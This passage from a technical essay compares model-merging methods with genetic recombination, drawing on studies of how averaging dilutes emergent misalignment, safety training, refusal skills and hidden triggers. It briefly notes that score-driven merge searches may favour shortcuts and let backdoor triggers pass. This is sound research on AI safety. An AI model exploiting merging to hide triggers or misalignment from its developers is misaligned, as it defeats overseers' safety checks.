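A strong enough partner model can remove both behaviours at once. When Zhou and Rodolà stopped matching the lengths of the task vectors, a 10 percent share for the retrieval model was enough to remove both, which they attribute to that model's strong aligning effect. The mathematics model, merged the same way, still removed the emergent behaviour first.

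Zhou and Rodolà attribute this to redundancy. They kept random subsets of a misaligned model's changes, without merging the model, and the trained behaviour survived better than the emergent behaviour in all 30 comparisons. With 60 percent of the changes left, the trained behaviour kept roughly 30 percent of its strength on Qwen and 20 percent on Llama, while the emergent behaviour never kept more than about 10 percent. Apparently, many subsets of the changes can produce the bad advice, but fewer can produce the general misalignment.

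They also compared keeping the largest weight changes with keeping the same number chosen at random. On Qwen, the largest quarter preserved 74 percent of the emergent behaviour and 86 percent of the trained behaviour, but a random quarter preserved neither. They conclude that a merge destroys behaviour by altering the direction of the change, and that losing small changes does little harm.

That conclusion seems too strong, because random dropping is also a form of dilution. If one drops half of the changes at random and doesn't enlarge the rest, roughly half the effect remains. Dropping a random quarter left the Qwen medical model with 48 percent of its emergent behaviour and 67 percent of its trained behaviour, which is close to what a random partner with a quarter of the weight did. Zhou and Rodolà also report that scaling the change down without a partner gave the same ordering. So shortening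 the change may be enough to produce the gap, without altering its direction.

A threshold could also explain it. Medical questions resemble the medical training data, so fine-tuning probably pushes those answers harder than answers to general questions. If both pushes shrink by the same factor, the weaker one will be the first to fall below the level needed to change an answer.

### Why TIES did worse than averaging

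TIES ought to preserve unshared behaviour better than a plain average, because it averages only the changes that have the elected sign. A large change that only one model made should therefore stay undiluted, as it did in the earlier worked example.

Zhou and Rodolà found the opposite. The table shows the percentage retained on Qwen when they diluted a misaligned model with one that lacked the behaviour. Each pair of numbers gives the emergent behaviour first, then the trained one.

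| Method | 10% share for the partner | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 85 / 85 | 55 / 70 | 34 / 50 | 5 / 28 |
| DARE | 86 / 85 | 56 / 76 | 30 / 55 | 7 / 33 |
| TIES | 48 / 66 | 26 / 50 | 8 / 30 | 1 / 9 |
| TIES with DARE | 55 / 73 | 39 / 59 | 13 / 36 | 2 / 18 |

When the partner model's share was only 10 percent, TIES removed half of the emergent behaviour and a third of the trained behaviour. The ranking of methods was much the same on Llama. At equal shares, every method removed nearly all of both behaviours.

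One reason may be that the earlier example, in which only one constituent changed a given weight, doesn't describe these models. A LoRA fine-tune usually changes nearly every weight in the layers it covers, so most weights have two competing changes, at least before trimming.

The averaging step can also weaken a change, depending on how the software applies the shares. Suppose both models changed a weight by the same amount, the misaligned model has a 90 percent share, and the software multiplies each change by its share before TIES averages them. The table gives the merged change as a fraction of the misaligned model's original change.

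| Partner's change | Plain weighted average | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 |
| Opposite direction | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mean, if both are equally common | 0.9 | 0.7 |

TIES gains a little where the models disagree and loses half where they agree. By this calculation, TIES with a 10 percent partner share should leave as much of the original change as a plain average with a 30 percent share, and TIES with a 30 percent share should leave as much as a plain average with a 40 percent share. The second prediction fits the Qwen results well (8 and 30 percent, against 5 and 28). The first fits less well, because TIES keeps somewhat more than predicted. The calculation ignores trimming and assumes equal changes, so it can only be part of the explanation.

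Zhou and Rodolà describe the methods designed to reduce interference as the most destructive to both kinds of behaviour, and somewhat more damaging to the emergent kind. Much of that extra damage could come from stronger dilution. It is fairer to compare methods at settings where they keep the same amount of the trained behaviour. TIES kept 50 percent of it at a partner share of 20 percent, and plain averaging kept 50 percent at a share of 30 percent. At those settings, the emergent behaviour was at 26 percent with TIES and 34 percent with plain averaging, a much smaller difference than when both methods used the same share.

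### Abilities that no constituent has

Dilution can only weaken a behaviour that one of the averaged models already has, but developers sometimes want an ability that appears only when one model learns several tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà tested such a case with activation oracles, which are models trained to read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. One oracle had learned to classify activations, another had learned to answer questions about the instructions behind them, and a third had learned both tasks. The ability that emerged from learning both was extracting a secret word that another model had been trained to hide.

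The jointly trained oracle found the secret word 23.7 percent of the time, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5 percent. Merges of the two single-task oracles scored between 6.2 and 12.6 percent. The best merge recovered 53 percent of the joint oracle's ability to find secret words, but 84 percent of its ability at classification, which it was trained to do.

No choice of coefficients helped because joint training had moved the weights in directions that neither kind of single-task training took by itself. On Qwen3 8B, the best combination of the two single-task changes could reproduce only 37 percent of the squared length of the joint oracle's weight change. The missing part scored zero on its own, but as Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it to the best combination, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7 to 23.7 percent. The two single-task changes were nearly orthogonal, so they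 weren't cancelling each other.

### Diluting safety training with the base model

Of the behaviours they want to keep, developers would worry most about losing those from safety training. Averaging a safety-trained model with the model it came from is the simplest way to see how dilution affects them. The base model's task vector is zero, so the merge only shrinks the weight changes from safety training, without any interference.

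Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this with public Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, mainly using SLERP. They wanted to correct the severe overconfidence caused by instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. They measured overconfidence by calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated probability of being right and how often it is right. The results below are for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

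| Measure | Base model | 50% instruction-tuned | 90% instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (%) | 19.4 | 47.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Hard mathematics (%) | 16.3 | 43.0 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Avoiding toxic language (higher is safer) | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Hazardous knowledge (lower is safer) | 56.2 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | 0.024 | 0.265 | 0.430 | 0.533 |
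| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro (%) | 42.4 | 44.1 | 41.4 | 39.8 |

An equal mix of the two models halved the calibration error on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and was more accurate than either model. For someone who cares about reliable answers, averaging removed part of a defect and improved the model.

Moving just 10 percent of the way back to the base model erased about two-thirds of the improvement instruction tuning had made in toxicity scores (higher is better). The model still followed instructions and did mathematics almost as well as before, so a developer who checked only the usual skill benchmarks would have missed the loss. At the same point, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters lost the whole improvement, falling from 82.8 to 58.1, below its base model's 60.3.

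Hazardous knowledge hardly changed because it was already in the base model and instruction tuning had barely affected it.

Hu and colleagues argue that the base model sets a safety floor, because it is already public and, they say, no merge was less safe. But in their own figures, every Qwen merge scored slightly below the base model on toxicity, and most scored slightly worse on hazardous knowledge. The differences are at most 2.5 points and may be noise. Even if no merge is less safe than the base model, merging could still lose the added safety of the instruction-tuned model, which someone may have wanted to keep.

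### Safety training in one model or in all of them

Whether a merge preserves safety training depends on when that training took place and how many of the fine-tunes received it. If all the fine-tunes start from a model that has already had safety training, the training is part of θ₀, which enters the merge at full strength whatever the coefficients are. If every fine-tune received the same safety training later, it is in the shared part of the task vectors, and a plain average keeps it. If only one of K fine-tunes received it, the average keeps 1/K of the change, and the toxicity scores suggest that even a small reduction can remove much of the training's effect.

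Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested the first arrangement in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* They took Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and fine-tuned five versions of it on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained three for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, and two for a combination. They compared merging these five models with training one model on all the data, and repeated the comparison with a Mistral model.

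Llama 3 Instruct scored 91.2 on Salad-Bench, a safety test, before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models scored between 89.8 and 92.4, and their merges scored between 88.0 and 92.2. Twelve established merging methods and a new one all left the safety behaviour that the test measures almost unchanged, although some of them handled the task vectors very differently. Fine-tuning had done little damage to that behaviour, so merging had little damage to carry over.

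The comparison with data mixing gave a less clear-cut result. Yang and colleagues averaged each model's relative improvement over its starting model across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Approach | Llama 3 (%) | Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single fine-tune | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Best of three ways to mix the data | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| Plain average | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| TIES | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| TSV-Merge | 13.0 | 2.5 |
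| RESM | 15.0 | 3.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data. That holds for TSV-Merge and for RESM, their refinement of it, but plain averaging did worse than the best data mixture on both models and, on Llama, worse than the best single fine-tune. Most of the large gains on Llama came from OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. OR-Bench scores rose from 27.0 to 69.3 with RESM, while safety in the narrower sense hardly changed.

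Fine-tuning on a speciality can undo some of the starting model's safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* describes this problem in expert models and addresses it by mixing an alignment task vector into Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance. The merged experts became substantially safer, with little or no loss on tests of their speciality. Here merging adds safety rather than diluting it. The safety change comes from one constituent, and the developer chooses that constituent's share so that enough of the change survives.

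If every specialist has lost the same part of its safety training, averaging their weights will not restore it.

Hammoud and colleagues' *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, as Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues recount in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026). Hammoud and colleagues' remedy was to use safety data when choosing how much each model should count. But a misaligned model doesn't always spoil a merge. In Zhou and Rodolà's merges, nearly all the general misalignment disappeared when a harmless partner had half of the weight. Which model's behaviour prevails depends on the lengths of their task vectors and on how sharply each behaviour responds to dilution. Song and Zheng warn that a merge can behave unsafely even when each constituent looked safe.

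### Two safety skills in one merge

A merge can also preserve one kind of safety training while weakening another. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. One learned to grade medical requests for harm on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two in equal shares.

| Model | Grading harm correctly (%) | Refusing harmful requests (%) | Answering harmless requests (%) |
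|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Refusal survived in every merge, but the ability to grade harm almost disappeared. The merged models did worse at grading than random guessing among the four levels.

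Sign conflict doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the two task vectors were almost orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011. But the refusal model's task vector was four to five times as long as the grading model's in every layer, probably because the refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. Refusal is the cruder skill, but TIES favours larger changes, so it kept the refusal model's sign for 73.5 percent of the weights where the two signs differed.

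Choudhary and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new refusal model on only 9,000 examples to make its weight changes smaller. If large changes had destroyed the grading skill, smaller ones should have preserved more of it. With a plain average, grading accuracy instead fell slightly, from 12.7 to 10.5 percent. Only TIES with DARE recovered some of the skill, reaching 20.0 percent, but its refusal rate dropped to 29.2 percent, about the same as the base model's.

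For the plain average, a simpler explanation is that halving the grading model's changes was enough to disable it. Grading requires the model to give its answer in a particular form and pick the right level, which the base model almost never did. Averaging the grading model with the base model would test this explanation, because that merge would contain no refusal training. Choudhary and colleagues suggest a different check, in which the original two models are merged after their task vectors are scaled to the same length.

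One also can't tell from the network's parts whether a skill has survived. Choudhary and colleagues looked in each model for a minimal set of attention heads that its task needed. The merged models still depended on 49 to 65 percent of the heads that the grading model had needed, but they could no longer grade.

### Telling selective removal from general weakening

If a merged model shows less of a defect than the fine-tuned model that contributed it, averaging may have removed the defect selectively, or it may have weakened everything that model learned in fine-tuning. To tell which, a developer has to measure three things in the base model, each fine-tuned model and the merge: the defect, the skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach, and an ability the base model already had. The last is needed because a merge that damages the whole network will also make a defect disappear.

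Zhou and Rodolà's retention formula puts the first two on the same scale. For example, Choudhary and colleagues' refusal model had an obvious defect. It refused 26.2 percent of harmless requests, while the base model refused 7.1 percent.

| | Refuses harmful requests (%) | Skill retained (%) | Refuses harmless requests (%) | Defect retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.7 | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |
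| Refusal model | 88.0 | 100 | 26.2 | 100 |
| Plain average | 81.1 | 88 | 19.0 | 62 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 90 | 25.7 | 97 |

By this measure the plain average was selective. It kept most of the skill and removed over a third of the defect, while TIES kept nearly all of both. The grading model answered every harmless request, so its training may have counteracted the defect as well as diluting it. Choudhary and colleagues didn't take the third measurement, of general knowledge or reasoning.

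Hu and colleagues averaged the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with its base model in different proportions. The equal mix kept 47 percent of the calibration error that tuning had added and 49 percent of the gain in following instructions. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was higher than either model's, so the network was undamaged, but the defect and the skill had both weakened by about half. With 90 percent of the weight on the instruction-tuned model, the mix kept 80 percent of the added error and 98 percent of the gain in following instructions, but only 35 percent of the gain in the toxicity score. Whether averaging appears to spare wanted behaviour therefore depends on which behaviours the developer measures.

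A merge of several fine-tunes also needs to be compared with a scaled-down version of the constituent that has the defect. The developer can shrink that constituent's task vector, without adding any other model, until its trained skill is as weak as it is in the merge. If the defect is then equally weak in both, the other constituents did no more than moving back towards the base model would have done.

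## Whether averaging does what genetic recombination does

Genetic recombination can remove a harmful mutation completely and leave useful genes at full strength. Averaging weakens everything that only one model has, good or bad. Both can produce offspring with fewer defects than their parents, but because they work differently, they succeed against different kinds of defects.

### Muller's ratchet

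In an asexual population, each offspring is a copy of its one parent plus any new mutations. Some mutations are harmful, and later mutations very rarely reverse them. If only a handful of individuals have the fewest harmful mutations, a flood might kill them all, or all their offspring might happen to acquire new harmful mutations. The population is then very unlikely to rebuild that group. The best remaining individuals have at least one more harmful mutation than the lost group had, and eventually they disappear by chance too. The geneticist Hermann Muller compared this process to a ratchet in 1964, and Joseph Felsenstein named it Muller's ratchet in 1974.

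Lively (2024), in *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*, gives a formula for the expected size of the best group:

n₀ = N e^(−U/s).

In a population of 100,000, with an average of 0.2 new harmful mutations per offspring and each mutation reducing fitness by 2%, the best group has only about five members. In a simulation of this case, the ratchet clicked four times in 400 generations. The ratchet clicks slowly when the best group is large. Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026), in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, note that a click is certain eventually, but that nobody has found a formula for the rate.

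Recombination can rebuild the best group after it has been lost. In the standard model, an offspring takes each gene whole from one parent or the other (Beltrán del Río, Stephens and Rosenblueth, 2012, *Is modularity the reason why recombination is so ubiquitous?*). Two parents with different mutations can therefore have offspring with neither parent's mutations (Felsenstein, 1988, *Sex and the Evolution of Recombination*). In a model of mostly asexual plants, a recombination rate of only 6 percent restored the best group within one generation cycle (*A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation*). How well recombination purges mutations also depends on how genes interact, because reshuffling can break up useful combinations (*Multidimensional Epistasis and the Transitory Advantage of Sex*).

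### Two parents with different defects

We can compare the average of two fine-tuned models that each have a different defect with the offspring of two parents that each have a different harmful gene. In this example the two genes are unlinked, meaning that inheriting one doesn't change the chance of inheriting the other.

| | Share of offspring | First defect | Second defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination | 25% | Absent | Absent |
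| | 25% | Full strength | Absent |
| | 25% | Absent | Full strength |
| | 25% | Full strength | Full strength |
| Averaging | 100% | Half strength | Half strength |

The mean strength of each defect is one half in both cases. Recombination alone hasn't reduced the average number of defects, which is one in both the parents and the offspring. But the offspring differ in how many defects they have, so selection can favour the quarter with none. Felsenstein points out that without recombination, selection between the two parents would stall, because with one defect each they are equally fit.

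Averaging produces only one model, so there are no variants to select from. If both defects are hidden triggers that stop working at half strength, the averaged model behaves like an offspring that inherits neither defect, and the developer gets it on the first attempt. If the defects are memorised text, the averaged model keeps some of both.

Recombination has a larger advantage when the parents also have useful traits to keep. Suppose each parent has one that the other lacks, and all four genes are unlinked. One offspring in 16 will have both useful traits and neither defect. A breeder has to produce enough offspring to get one of these and be able to recognise it, but it will have the useful traits at full strength. Averaging the parents gives all four traits at half strength, which is as good only if half strength is enough for the useful traits to work and too little for the defects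 to show.

Averaging handles large numbers of tiny errors better than recombination does. Selection can remove a mutation only if it makes a noticeable difference to fitness. In simulations of gut bacteria in *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes*, weakly harmful mutations were so frequent that fitness declined even when the recombination rate was well above any estimated for real bacteria. Averaging can reduce thousands of small independent errors at once because it doesn't need to detect them.

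Merging would still differ from genetic recombination if developers swapped weights at random instead of averaging them. Suppose a behaviour depends on equal changes to 10,000 weights in one model, and a developer builds offspring by taking each weight at random from that model or a second one. Almost every offspring would get between 49 and 51 percent of the changes, so it would have the behaviour at about half strength, much as the averaged model does. To recombine models the way organisms recombine genes, a developer would need to find and swap parts of the network that each carry a whole behaviour.

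### Blending inheritance

Averaging is closer to a theory of heredity that biologists abandoned. Darwin, like most people of his time, believed that offspring were a blend of their parents. If x and y are the two parents' deviations from the population mean in some trait, such as height, a blended child has the deviation (x + y)/2. When parents pair at random and each deviation has variance v, the variance among the children is

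(v + v)/4 = v/2.

Blending therefore halves the heritable variation in every generation, so after ten generations less than a thousandth would be left unless something kept creating more. *A century of variance* (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018) explains that this was a serious problem for Darwin because natural selection needs variation to act on. Mendel's discovery that parents pass on genes whole solved the problem, because recombination reshuffles genes without averaging them.

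The calculation is the same as the v/K rule for model soups, with K = 2. Supporters of soups see the loss of variance as a benefit because they regard the differences between the models as errors. For a breeder, those differences include the improvements that selection is meant to find.

In 1867, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory because blending inheritance would halve a rare favourable trait at every cross until it disappeared. A rare defect would disappear in the same way, falling to 1/32 of its strength after five crosses with partners that lacked it. But if each model in a series of merges brings its own defect, the total doesn't fall. Averaging two such models leaves two defects at half strength. Averaging the result with a third model leaves two defects at a quarter strength and one at half, which still add up to one full defect. Repeated merging therefore helps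 only if the defects become too weak to affect behaviour.

### A population-genetic model of merging

In September 2026, Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applied the mathematics of population genetics to models that learn from or merge with one another. He represents a model's knowledge as a list of items, such as facts or skills, each with a probability. A child is made in three steps:

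1. Draw n samples from the parent's distribution.
2. Add m samples of verified real data, if there are any.
3. Set the child's probabilities to the frequencies of the items in the combined sample.

Training each model only on samples from the previous one, without real data, is the Wright–Fisher process, biologists' standard model of how gene frequencies change by chance. Gilestro measures diversity by H, the probability that two samples drawn from a model are different items. If H starts at H₀ and each model is trained on n samples, its expected value after t generations is H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ. Rare items disappear first, and a lineage that has lost an item can't recover it from its own output.

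Adding fresh real data in each generation maintains diversity, as immigration does in an isolated population. If m of the n samples in each generation are real, and m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation therefore preserves about two-thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve about 95 percent, however large n is.

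The model assumes that a child copies its sample exactly, which real networks don't do. In Gilestro's tests, two kinds of sequence-generating network gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than the model predicts. An image generator favoured common items and lost diversity faster.

Gilestro compares the permanent loss of items to Muller's ratchet, but he doesn't model the build-up of harmful mutations. His lineages lose skills instead of gaining defects, and none of his experiments tests whether merging removes a planted defect. The framework is therefore better evidence about whether merging preserves skills than about whether it removes defects.

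Gilestro's table of parallels pairs merging with recombination, but his analysis treats averaging as blending. He compares a child that learns from one parent chosen at random with a child that learns from the average of all N parents' output distributions, where each parent may hold a rare item. Averaging makes the item up to N times more likely to be present in what the child learns from, but N times rarer when it is present. Gilestro proves that these effects cancel for very rare items, so the child is equally likely to keep the item either way. For more common items, averaging is safer. The proof concerns averages of outputs, so he applies it to averages of weights only by analogy.

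He contrasts averaging with a "union", which gives each item the highest probability it has in any parent. The practical version is routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the one trained for it. Both preserve rare skills but would also preserve rare defects. A union needs a verifier to decide what to keep, and routing leaves the chosen specialist's faults in place.

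Gilestro tested averaging and routing on specialists trained with LoRA from Qwen2.5 models. On hard tasks with a 7-billion-parameter base, the average scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist, and routing scored 0.50. On easier tasks, merges of three specialists beat all their parents, scoring 0.65 against 0.59 with a small base and 0.87 against 0.81 with the larger one. He equates this with the Fisher–Muller effect, in which recombination brings together useful mutations that arose in different individuals. But averaging weights can also combine skills if each skill still works when diluted. His results on hard tasks suggest that averaging did dilute the skills, since recombination would have kept them at full strength on those tasks too.

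### Merging over several generations

Most experiments merge models once, but recombination acts over many generations. Gilestro followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for six generations. In each generation, every lineage learned one of six skills from 300 new examples and reviewed earlier skills with 150 old ones. Gilestro then averaged some lineages' trained weights with a partner's, using whichever of three mixing ratios scored best on held-out questions. The table gives accuracy across all six skills after the final generation.

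| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.792 |
| Merge for two generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |

Merging helped at first, when partners had skills that a lineage lacked. Lineages that could decline a merge initially led those that never merged by 0.68 to 0.60, but the lead later disappeared. Lineages that had to merge every time collapsed from the fourth generation. Merging with an ancestor did them far less damage than merging with a contemporary.

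Gilestro first suspected that the collapse came from skills with conflicting answer formats, such as "yes/no" and "1/2" for a choice between two options. But when he left the conflicting skills until the last two generations, the lineages collapsed before then. The number of skills and the length of training rose together in every version of the experiment, so he couldn't separate their effects. Longer training probably also moved the weights further from the base, which could be another cause, given Lee and colleagues' results on merge collapse.

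He also added selection by replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation. This sped up early progress without raising the final level. Every lineage eventually learned all six skills anyway, so selection and merging could add little. The experiment shows that repeated averaging can destroy skills, but it isn't a good test of whether selection among merges could remove defects.

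### Adding selection to averaging

A greedy soup adds some selection, since it keeps a model only if adding it doesn't lower held-out accuracy. But it accepts or rejects whole models, so it can exclude a defect only by excluding that model's skills as well. Gilestro instead selected among the offspring, making many merges of the same parents in random proportions and keeping the one that scored best on held-out questions. On hard tasks, the chosen merge beat a fixed-proportion merge for every training seed, including one for which the fixed-proportion merge failed badly.

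Evolutionary merging repeats this kind of selection over many rounds. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) combined TIES and DARE and let an evolutionary algorithm choose the settings for each layer, based on scores on the tasks they wanted the merged model to do. Song and Zheng describe a second version of the search that rearranges or repeats whole layers from different models. Either version can take one layer mostly from one parent and the next mostly from another, which is closer to recombination than using one coefficient throughout. Mixing layers this way could separate a skill from a defect if the two depended on different layers.

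The algorithm in these searches evolves recipes, meaning lists of merge settings, and often combines the recipes themselves by averaging. One common algorithm, CMA-ES, works as follows, according to *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024):

1. Draw a set of candidate recipes at random around a central one.
2. Build and score the merged models.
3. Take a weighted average of the best recipes as the new centre.
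4. Adjust how widely to search, and repeat.

The third step is blending, which would use up the variation if the first step didn't create more in every round. Followers of the blending theory of inheritance had to assume a similar constant supply of new variation to explain why offspring still differed.

Other searches use operators that preserve variation better. *Model Merging* (2026) describes evolving mathematics models for Japanese, Romanian, German and Dutch with simulated binary crossover. This operator uses two parents' settings to make two children with the same mean as the parents but a spread that can be smaller or larger. For example, coefficients of 0.2 and 0.6 might become 0.1 and 0.7. The search kept 25 recipes for seven rounds and mostly scored them on 20 problems, so one lucky answer could change a recipe's score by five percentage points.

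Some methods keep a population of models as well as recipes. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) pairs models at random, merges each pair into one offspring, and replaces an existing model with the offspring if the offspring scores higher. *EvoGM* (2026) uses the best merged models from one round as the parents of the next. These methods come closest to a breeding population, but each offspring is still a blend of its parents' weights.

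Evolutionary searches that merge models also run into the old problem of disappearing variation. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes et al., 2025) found that crossover made an ordinary genetic algorithm improve faster at first, but the algorithm then settled on a worse solution than it did without crossover because its models had become too alike. The paper's own method, which keeps the population diverse by making models compete, reached the highest accuracy. With less competition, the search settled earlier on a poor result.

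Even a diverse population won't lose a defect unless the score penalises it. Natural selection acts against any mutation that makes an organism leave fewer offspring. An evolutionary search that scores merged models on mathematics problems doesn't select against a hidden trigger, and it may favour a shortcut that raises the score. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a search that first estimates the quality of merge recipes without building the models, then tests a few of them on reasoning benchmarks. A defect that doesn't affect reasoning could pass through both stages. To use such a search against defects, a developer would have to know what to look for and include tests for it in the score, whereas plain averaging dilutes even defects that nobody has noticed.

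### Defects that every parent has

Recombination cannot remove a harmful version of a gene that is fixed in a population, meaning that every member has only that version. Averaging likewise keeps whatever the models share, and fine-tunes of one base model often have correlated defects.

After Muller's ratchet clicks, every individual may have at least one harmful mutation even though no single mutation is fixed, meaning shared by the whole population. Recombination can then still rebuild a genome free of harmful mutations, just as averaging can dilute every defect in a set of models that all have different ones. Once a mutation is fixed, the healthy version can return only through a reverse mutation or an immigrant that carries it.

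Selection can spread one individual's healthy gene through a population until every member has it at full strength. By contrast, if nine models share a defect and a developer adds one without it, a plain average of all ten still has the defect at 90 percent of its strength.

Developers have one advantage over natural populations because they still have the base model, an ancestor without the defects that fine-tuning introduced. Gilestro compares merging with an ancestor to using a seed bank to breed old plants with their descendants. But the base model also lacks the fine-tuned skills, so averaging with it weakens those skills along with the defects.

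### Changes that are harmful only together

Interference between models resembles genetic incompatibility in hybrids. When two populations live apart, each accumulates genetic changes that work with the rest of its own genome. The two sets of changes have never occurred together, and some combinations may be harmful. These harmful combinations, called Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibilities, can make hybrids infertile or kill them. The number of possible clashes grows roughly with the square of the number of changes, because each change in one population can clash with each change in the other. The loss from merging two models also grows approximately with the square of how far apart they have moved.

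The earlier two-weight network shows how this can happen in a merge. One model doubled the first weight and halved the second, and the other did the reverse. Taking each weight whole from one parent or the other gives four equally likely offspring. Two have a matching pair and work, one makes the signal four times too strong, and one makes it four times too weak. Averaging made the signal only 56 percent too strong, so it avoids the worst offspring, but it never produces the working ones, which selection could have kept.

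Gilestro looked for incompatibilities by teaching pairs of models contradictory rules. He trained small image classifiers from a common base, labelling some classes differently for each copy. As the share of relabelled classes rose, the averaged model's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. Matching up the hidden units before averaging didn't help. In a similar test, two language models learned to sort lists in opposite directions when the question didn't specify a direction. Each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25 on these questions, while the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 across three training seeds.

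These conflicts are more like two versions of one gene than like Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibilities. A child that inherits either sorting rule whole can follow it, but an averaged model has half of each. Recombination would therefore handle these conflicts better than averaging does.

For a closer parallel, Gilestro trained pairs of classifiers separately, giving each the classes the other lacked so that their labels didn't contradict. Even after up to 6.4 times as much training as the base model had received, the classifiers showed no incompatibility. Each had forgotten the other's classes and scored about 0.50, but the model made by averaging their weights scored 0.955. Language models trained on separate tasks also merged better after 12 passes over the data than after one.

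Gilestro concludes that contradictory rules ruin merges and divergence doesn't. That is too broad, because other researchers have ruined merges by training the constituent models for longer. His experiments used small classifiers and LoRA fine-tunes, whereas most of the known collapses of merged large language models involved specialists whose weights had moved much further. But Kozodoi and colleagues did find damage from overtraining with LoRA, so the kind of task may matter too.

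He then tested whether developers could predict a bad merge by comparing both parents' answers to the same questions. Across 39 pairs of specialists, those that disagreed more tended to have a larger loss after merging, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The cosine between the parents' weight changes had a higher correlation with the loss, 0.60, but that was because pairs with conflicting rules had also trained on the same questions. When he added pairs that shared questions without conflicting, the correlation fell to 0.03. The differences between the predictors weren't statistically significant, and disagreement can reveal a conflict only on questions that someone thinks to ask.
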